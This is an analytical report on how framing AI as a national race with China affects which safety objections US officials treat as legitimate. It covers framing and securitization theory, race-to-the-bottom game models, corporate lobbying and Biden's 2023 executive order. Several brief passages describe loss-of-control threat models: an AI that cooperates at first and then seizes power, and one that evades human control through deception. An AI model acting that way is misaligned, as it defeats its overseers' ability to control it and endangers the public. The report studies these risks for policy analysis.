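# How national-greatness framing of AI changes which safety objections count as legitimate in US policy debates

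## What the framing says and what makes a safety objection count

National-greatness framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) as a test of the nation's standing, which makes leading in it a patriotic duty. US presidents, members of Congress and company executives have argued in these terms, usually with China as the rival. A safety objection is a claim that an AI system or policy risks serious harm and that someone should change, delay or stop it. Such objections often cause delay, which the framing treats as a national loss. Officials act on some of them anyway and dismiss others as obstruction, by which they mean that the objection serves mainly to slow the nation down, whatever its merits. The framing may cause officials to sort objections this way, or it may only accompany decisions they would have made for reasons of money, party or evidence. It is hard to tell which, especially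 when several similar claims are confused with one another.

### Greatness, security and competitiveness

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump spoke at an AI summit in Washington and signed a set of executive orders. "Winning this competition will be a test of our capacities," he said, according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, and he compared the moment to the dawn of the space age. He also criticized technology companies for building factories in China and hiring workers in India. LatestLY's *Those Days Are Over* quotes him as saying that winning would demand "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty" in Silicon Valley. These remarks concern what Americans owe their country, not what any AI system can do. In this framing, a person who wants to slow the work down is failing in a duty.

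The claim that AI matters to national security is narrower than the national-greatness framing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) introduced an order meant to "strengthen America's cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure" and direct agencies to defend their own systems. Someone who worries about AI safety can accept all of these aims.

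Another claim, that US firms should stay competitive, concerns costs and markets. Trump also made this claim in the July speech, telling the executives in the room that "you can't have one state holding you up". He was asking for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. A company lawyer could make the same case without appealing to patriotism, by adding up the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules.

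One rough way to separate the three claims is by what would count as a reply to each. An engineer can reply to the security claim by showing whether a network is exposed. An economist can reply to the competitiveness claim by citing compliance costs. It is much less clear what would count as a reply to a claim about national standing, since a safety objection usually doesn't address how nations rank.

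Official texts seldom separate the claims. The June 2026 fact sheet listed global leadership in AI innovation and the protection of infrastructure as purposes of a single order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains that order to legislators, also noted that the order ties cybersecurity to economic goals and American leadership.

The race frame is the further claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them will win. It can be used with or without the language of greatness. The 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission, as reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens with "America is in a race for global technology dominance". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* documented that the phrase was routine in Congress by early 2026. Brett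 Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked the race while his committee worked on a bill to waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, invoked it for coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it against the administration, which had allowed the export of some AI chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that speakers use the story to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Because the frame is used to support both deregulation and tighter export controls, it cannot by itself determine what officials do, and anyone who claims it caused a given decision has to account for that.

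### Three tools for reading the framing

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that a person frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and making them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A complete frame consists of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, in which a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral judgement and US support for the other side the remedy.

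A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman's evidence was an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it.

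One sentence in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains all four parts. It says that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to go on leading the world in AI. The problem is the possible loss of leadership, and the cause is bureaucracy. The phrase "red tape" supplies the moral judgement, because nobody uses it for a rule they think worthwhile. The remedy is to remove the rules. The sentence doesn't acknowledge that a rule might protect someone, so in this framing, anyone who proposes mandatory testing is proposing more bureaucracy.

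Placement and vocabulary convey some of the framing without any argument. The site menu on the page for the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the top priorities, above the economy and national security. The fact sheet is about a September 2026 order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Entman relayed the sociologist William Gamson's warning that once such a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks sounding less credible or not being understood at all. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody.

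The second tool concerns who gets into the debate. In *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 study of the press and Vietnam, Daniel Hallin drew two circles, one inside the other, a diagram that the press critic Rosen (2009) explained for a general audience. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, where journalists feel no need to present an opposing view. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and where journalists give both sides. Everything outside is the sphere of deviance, which holds the views that journalists and the political mainstream "reject as unworthy of being heard".

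The AI Action Plan also says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", which places both the existence of the race and the need to win it in the sphere of consensus. Roll Call reported that Meeks, from the other party, saw "an overwhelming consensus" in favour of American leadership. Debate over how to win, whether by cutting rules or by withholding chips, is legitimate controversy, but questioning whether to race at all would then fall into the sphere of deviance.

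That last placement is a prediction, and there is evidence against it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, described four years of US policy as a clash between a safety narrative and a race narrative in which neither displaced the other. Views also move between spheres, usually without anyone announcing it. Rosen noted that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it. According to a Los Angeles Times review of Hallin's *The Uncensored War*, journalists began to question policy only when the government looked indecisive. If the same pattern holds in AI policy, which Hallin did not study, objections should gain more acceptance when officials disagree among themselves than when critics improve their arguments.

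Securitization theory, the third tool, explains how an issue can leave ordinary debate. A speaker presents something as a threat to survival and on that ground asks to set the usual rules aside. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), treating security as a kind of politics that speakers can bring to almost any subject. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) lists the five sectors where they saw this happen: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka reviewed the later research in *‘Securitization’ revisited* and distinguished four roles: the actor who declares the threat, the "referent subject" that does the threatening, the "referent object" under threat, and an audience. The speaker has only attempted a securitization until the audience accepts the claim.

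In the July 2025 speech, which is included in the government's compilation of presidential documents, Trump announced a policy to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Trump is the actor. The referent subject, or threat, is foreign adversaries, whose algorithms might otherwise control the planet American children live on. The referent object, or what is threatened, is the nation's values and freedom. "Whatever it takes" is the request for exceptional means. The fit is only partial, because Trump also said in the speech that the country was getting along very well with China and that he wanted rules, provided they were smart, and neither remark belongs in a speech about survival.

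It is harder still to establish whether the audience accepted the framing. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka found that researchers had no agreed test of acceptance. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair won the formal consent of Parliament without the moral support of the British public. A president who speaks of an AI race could likewise win a vote in Congress or the support of the public without winning both.

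People who fear AI also make securitizing moves. A warning that superintelligent AI could end the human species is a claim about survival, and people have used it to justify exceptional measures. Both camps securitize, though one names a foreign state as the threat and the other names AI itself, so securitization alone cannot explain why officials prefer one of them.

### When an objection is legitimate, and what people object to

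This report calls an objection legitimate if its holder gets a hearing, officials answer it on its merits, it can change a decision, and its holder isn't penalized for raising it. The term describes how people treat an objection, regardless of whether it is correct.

The hearing is the easiest to observe, from witness lists, published comments and records of meetings. Absences from these records can be as informative as appearances.

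Officials answer a safety objection on the merits when they dispute the likelihood of the harm or the burden of preventing it, but not when they question the critic's loyalty. Whether "China will not wait" addresses an objection depends on the objection. It is a fair reply to a proposal that the United States pause alone, since the harm might then come from elsewhere, but it has very little to do with a complaint that a chatbot endangers children.

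Signs that a safety objection influenced a decision include changes between drafts, delayed releases, and conditions attached to funding or approval. These signs do not prove that the objection caused the change, because officials may have had other reasons, and a critic who claims credit is not a neutral witness. The timing of the change can help establish the cause, as can any explanation officials gave before they knew how the decision would turn out.

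Penalties for objecting include dismissal, lost contracts and exclusion from later meetings. The Internet Governance Project reported that in 2026 critics of a federal scheme for reviewing new models called it voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against firms that stayed out. They cited the AI company Anthropic's dealings with the Department of War. A credible threat may leave no record, because people who expect a penalty tend to keep quiet, and their silence then looks like agreement.

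The burden of proof underlies all four signs. It determines whether the developer must first show that a system is safe or the critic must first show that it is dangerous. A critic who cannot meet that burden may still get a hearing by restating the objection in terms that officials already accept, such as cyber defence or child protection.

Some safety objections conflict with the race frame more directly than others. Objections about misuse for cyber or biological attack conflict with it least. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that both dangers are among the red lines in leading AI companies' voluntary commitments. The same capabilities appear in the paper's account of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. A model's capacity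 for such attacks can therefore be a reason both to restrict it and to build it first.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. This is a more fundamental objection, because a nation would gain nothing by being first to build a superintelligence it could not control. Some of those who fear loss of control imagine a system that cooperates at first and then seizes power. Others expect people to hand over one function after another until they no longer govern anything. Amadori and colleagues showed that people who expect AI to bring dominance and those who expect it to cause extinction largely agree about how fast it will advance. They disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence could keep it under control.

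Objections about bias and civil rights concern systems that treat people unfairly in hiring, credit, policing or public services. Objections about harm to children concern dangers such as sexual exploitation or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Neither depends on a forecast about superintelligence. Objections about jobs are widely shared. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

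Calls to slow down or cooperate internationally reject the premise of the race. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier, where companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The Internet Governance Project considered Anthropic's support for the letter incoherent, because the plan would need cooperation from China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips. Still, it is awkward to treat the idea as deviant when the signatories work for the firms that are supposed to be racing.

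### The race frame before 2025

The framing predates the current chatbots. On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI, before a subcommittee whose title included the word "Competitiveness". He said the United States led the field but that this could soon change. "Ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security, he said, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He also mentioned privacy and "potential threats". The five witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, a NASA laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and a cancer centre, and none represented a civil-rights, labour or consumer group. The Computing Research Association's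 *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. The link between foreign rivalry and lighter rules was therefore present from the start, in a mild form, and met little opposition at the hearing.

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans who framed AI as a race could now point to a rival with a stated goal and deadline. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and safety supervision, which fit less well with the picture of an unrestrained competitor.

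Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and urged large increases in federal research spending. But it also devoted whole chapters to the reliability of AI systems and to privacy and civil liberties, and wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission combined the race frame with a long list of safety measures, which counts against the idea that the frame inherently excludes them.

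*Mainframes*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to measure the rhetoric. CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for language that presented AI as a competition, such as an arms race, a Sputnik moment or a battle for talent. They sorted each use by whether the speaker wanted to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the frame itself.

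The number of articles using the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, before the Cruz hearing and China's plan. Most uses were explanatory. In the United States, those who used the frame to motivate action came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. These groups stood to gain money or authority from a faster pace, though they were also well placed to notice a real rival. CSET acknowledged that the findings were provisional. Three outlets are a small sample, and the search counted rivalry between companies as well as between states, so the 2015 peak cannot be used to date the contest with China in particular.

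CSET's researchers also warned that the perception of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investment in safety. Others had already challenged the frame directly, including Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 and Heather Roff in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. By the end of the period, a growing share of articles invoked the competition frame to motivate or to criticise.

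## The argument that a safety rule costs the nation its lead

When officials or companies oppose a safety rule because of China, they usually give only the conclusion. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the reasoning "conceals several premises" and that each deserves its own analysis. In the US debate there are about five:

1. The United States is in a race with China, and the prize is decisive.
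2. A country that gets ahead will stay ahead.
3. Safety rules slow the leader down.
4. China will not show restraint in return.
5. Losing the race would be worse than an AI accident.

If all five hold, the United States should reject the rule, or postpone it until the lead is secure.

Officials have stated several of these premises outright. The AI Action Plan opens with the claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will control global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Many in Washington go further. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, they believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, "wins a permanent strategic advantage". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, stated the fifth premise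 when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three types. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility argument is that it will change nothing. The jeopardy argument is that the reform, even if it works, will endanger something more valuable.

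Opponents of AI safety measures use all three arguments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a perversity argument to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He warned of grave threats from AI but said that a pause in US development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made a futility argument in January 2025 when he wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" A website opposing SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, made a jeopardy argument, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

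Hirschman did not think arguments of these types were always wrong. He found equally standard arguments among reformers, such as the warning that inaction will bring disaster, which is also common in AI safety. Distinguishing the types is useful because each must be judged on different evidence. Sacks's claim depends on what Beijing does, while the website's depends on how much a testing requirement would slow a company in California.

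### A rule for deciding

Suppose a safety rule lowers the probability of a serious accident by Δp and raises the probability of losing the lead by Δq. Let A be the loss from an accident, L the loss from falling behind, and C the direct cost of complying. An official who wants the smallest expected loss should adopt the rule if

Δp × A > Δq × L + C

Suppose a testing requirement cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent but raises the chance of losing the lead by half a percentage point. If an accident and a lost lead are each counted as 100 units of harm, and compliance as 0.2, the requirement averts 1 unit of expected harm and adds 0.7, so the official should adopt it. If losing the lead is counted as 1,000 units instead, the requirement adds 5.2, and the official should reject it, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI systems or the test. With these numbers,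 the verdict changes once the harm assigned to losing the lead exceeds 160 units.

| Case | Loss averted (Δp × A) | Price (Δq × L + C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses are 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Adopt |
| Losing the lead costs 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.2 | Reject |
| Both losses are 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.2 | Adopt |
| Losing the lead costs 1,000, but the rule raises that chance by only 0.05 points | 1.0 | 0.7 | Adopt |
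| Both losses are 100, but the rule cuts accident risk by only 0.2 points | 0.2 | 0.7 | Reject |

Each of Hirschman's three types of argument corresponds to a term in the inequality. In a perversity argument, Δp is negative; in a futility argument, it is near zero (the last row of the table); and in a jeopardy argument, Δq × L is large.

National-greatness framing mostly raises L. A lost export market has a price, but a nation's standing has no obvious one, so a speaker can make L as large as the argument needs. An official who treats L as unlimited will reject every rule that slows development at all. People who fear loss of control do something similar with A, since the harm of human extinction has no upper limit either. When both L and A are enormous and nobody can measure them, the decision depends on Δp and Δq, which engineers and economists can try to estimate. Voters may also weigh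 the two losses differently from officials.

A Lowy Institute essay describes Washington and Beijing as both understanding that AI is unsafe, but each fearing even more that the other will get it first. The essay observes that in an ordinary market, nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding.

The inequality is a simplification because it treats the two losses as separate and China's behaviour as fixed. A bad enough accident could itself make a country lose its lead, which would strengthen the case for the rule.

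### How a race changes the racers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that last assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety takes effort away from speed, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster gives everyone 0, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this implies it hurts all the competitors equally.

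Suppose two teams know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead by a margin d and chooses safety s. If the enmity between them is e, the follower can accept second place, which is worth (1 − e) × s on average, or cut its own safety to just below s − d and win, which is worth about s − d. It will accept second place only if (1 − e) × s is at least s − d, or s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore loses the race if it chooses safety above d/e. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win. With the same margin, its safety falls to 0.5 if enmity rises to 0.4, and to 0.2 if enmity reaches 1. The leader still wins in that last case, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

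The main result is a race to the bottom, in which each team cuts safety because the others might. Greater enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams can too. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

A president who tells the country that a rival's victory would be ruinous is in effect raising e. At e = 1 a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success, and the fifth premise of the race argument treats the rival's success as worse than a disaster. But the formula also gives the race argument some support, because a larger lead permits more safety. In this model, a government that widened its lead by restricting a rival's chips could be more careful. The model assumes a single prize and a single winner, so it cannot be evidence that the real contest has either.

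In later models, the outcome depends more on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. When the hazard is low, both race. When it is high, slowing down together is an equilibrium but racing is not, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety research favours slowing down but does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

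*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title states its finding, has a similar middle zone. In a simplified version of its game, players are either always safe or always unsafe. Both players being unsafe is the only equilibrium until the maximum chance of disaster reaches about 51.5 percent, and it remains an equilibrium up to about 92 percent. Between these thresholds, which follow from the game's payoffs and are not estimates for real AI, a player's best choice depends on what the other player will do. If each side believes that the other will never show restraint, both will race, and their belief will make the fourth premise true.

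Rivalry is only part of the pressure to develop AI quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from developers' impatience and from the risk each developer imposes on everyone else. Ending the contest between nations would not remove developers' impatience.

### Abiri's three tests

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the doctrine that a country should win first and write rules later, because an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The doctrine makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first exceeds the new dangers of arriving carelessly.

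Abiri relied on benchmark scores to assess how durable a lead is. On a public leaderboard, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American firms had far more money and computing power. A small gap has remained since then. In late 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

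A short lead is worth less, which lowers L in the decision rule, but it is also easier to lose, which raises Δq. Abiri stresses the first effect and says little about the second.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products in a supervised "sandbox" and cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. IBM reported that common standards for data provenance cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58 percent. These cases show that well-run rules can cause less delay than badly run ones, but they don't show that rules cause no delay. A review of about 9.9 months would still use up a lead of a few months. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the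 Dodd-Frank Act, which raised US banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri's evidence about China bears more directly on Sacks's "Obviously not". Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for its assessment. China therefore does restrain its companies, but the rules also enforce "core socialist values", so they are weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits meant to prevent loss of control over AI. Regulators also dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final version of the rules, which Abiri attributes to the same competitive pressure in Beijing.

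The last test, net strategic benefit, depends on what a country can do with a temporary lead. Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass misinformation easier in the near term and weakens the safeguards that keep biological weapons from small groups in the medium term; in the long term, countries may deploy systems they cannot control. Since capabilities spread, a country that races without safeguards also gives its adversaries the same dangerous tools a few months later. Abiri admits that accepting these dangers could be rational if a year of superiority delivered decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. The most serious defenders of the race argument have this possibility in mind.

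### Whether the race is real

Unlike most technologies, AI may be able to speed up its own development. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to bring dominance reason that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader will improve faster than anyone else and the gap will widen by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced US policymakers, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, a gap of a few months is a reason to hurry.

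Defenders also answer the claim that leads disappear by saying that algorithms leak but advanced chips are hard to copy. The analyst Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argued that a country's total computing power is the key factor, and that US controls have left China to make its own AI chips without TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In a debate at Johns Hopkins that IT Brief covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, took the same side. Gorman cited the chief executive of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, who had said that the bans left the firm short of advanced chips but that it had never been short of money.

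A country might also use its lead to improve safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner's proposal that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The United States would then offer its rivals a safety agreement from a position of strength. The lead in this proposal is the margin d in the Armstrong model. The argument is serious, but it doesn't count against safety rules in general, because a rule is one way to use a lead for safety. An official who wants the lead for this reason needs a plan for using it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration has one, and add that China might go to war before it let the United States get that far ahead.

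Vice President JD Vance has raised a different fear, that if America pauses over safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This fear rests on the assumption that China is also trying to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke disputed that assumption in The Wire China. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders have not made it a national target. The government's plans concentrate on getting existing AI into factories and services, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification.

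Other China specialists are less sure. CSET agreed that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but disputed that it has de-emphasised AGI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic points out that an earlier Chinese "megaproject" in AI spent only $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. The believer answers that the Politburo explicitly called for the development of AGI in the spring of 2023. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI, which Transformer reads as uncommitted. On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but the case that it is racing to build superintelligence is weak, which undermines the claim that there is a decisive prize more than the claim that there is a rivalry.

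Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two law professors writing in Lawfare, object to the race metaphor itself because AI has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or crippling the rival's research, and that officials who have that in mind should tell the public. They also argue that moving faster can help the country that is behind. OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic traced more than 16 million such exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

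Their answer to the argument from self-improving AI is more speculative. They write that a lasting lead would require exponential gains, but returns to technology usually diminish, and hardware and electricity would soon limit progress. Nobody knows yet how much AI will speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible, since AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says US labs might well reach superintelligence, but Chinese labs would follow, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb, unless the US advantage were decisive immediately.

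Arbel and Tokson grant that an American lead is worth having, but they object to using it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, cars and power plants. They also fear that talk of a race could create one, as each country interprets the other's investment as aggression and responds in kind. This is the middle zone of the game models, where beliefs about the other side determine the outcome. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race between the superpowers as real, but he describes it as barely controlled, with only money and physics to constrain it.

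US policy has not consistently treated L as unlimited. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is an odd choice if losing would be catastrophic. Sacks explained the choice by defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack" and arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips. But that makes the prize market share, which is valuable and finite. The Biden administration had restricted chip exports because it was pursuing a different prize, reaching AGI first. Officials in both administrations could say that America must win the race while disagreeing about what winning meant.

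### Who supplies the argument

Companies were making this argument to officials well before ChatGPT. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

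In early 2025 the administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including those on data centres, government purchases of AI and the use of copyrighted material for training. It argued that state AI laws could "undermine America's leadership position" by slowing innovation, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the copyright request as a case of using the race to argue against a specific regulation. Without the references to China, OpenAI is asking for free access to training data, which may or may not be good policy.

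Google stated the third premise explicitly in its submission, complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and competitiveness. It asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models.

Anthropic also endorsed American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, especially in energy. Like OpenAI, it proposed that the government share classified intelligence about threats. But it cited the same rivalry as a reason for more oversight, urging federal agencies to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Its submission shows that a company can accept the framing of AI as a race and still want the government to test models. Other safety-minded organisations also argue in these terms.

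Transformer's account has interests behind it too. The publication's main funder, as the article discloses, has close links with Anthropic and also paid for institutions that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. The account draws on research that its author conducted with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. Neither the funder's ties nor the companies' financial stake settles whether the argument is correct.

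Opponents of California's SB 1047 used this argument in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website that warned of a Chinese lead and urged Californians to contact their legislators. Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September on different grounds. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

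## How executive orders and national plans moved the burden of proof

A president can act on the race argument without waiting for Congress by issuing an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. An order cannot create a law, but it can determine what agencies demand of companies, and whether an official has to justify a rule or a company has to justify a product. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Both wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, but they disagreed about whether safety rules were part of leading.

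### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden began executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), by writing that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers and endanger national security. He also wrote that the speed of AI progress compelled the country to lead.

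Biden's definition of leadership included pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad, even with "our competitors", and was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". Because this definition treated writing safety rules as a way of leading, an official who accepted it could support a rule without seeming to give up the lead.

The main duty in Biden's order applied to companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order listed three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The federal definition therefore included loss of control, which many officials regarded as speculative.

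Biden told the Commerce Department to require three kinds of report from these companies:

- what models they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the work from attack;
- who held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up with modest computing power had nothing to report.

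The reporting section moved only part of the burden of proof. Developers had to hand over evidence about their models, but they didn't need permission to release them, and the section set no minimum test score. An official alarmed by a test result would still have needed some other legal power to stop the release.

The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, so a defence law supplied the authority for a safety duty. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an annotated edition of Trump's later plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Janet Egan described limits on chip exports as the main way Biden tried to protect the American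 lead. His administration saw no contradiction between trying to stay ahead of China and requiring American companies to share their test results.

### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a page in a legal database, lists the revocation as item (ggg) of order 14148, so it was one of dozens. Since Trump was cancelling Biden's orders in bulk, he might well have cancelled this one even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race with China.

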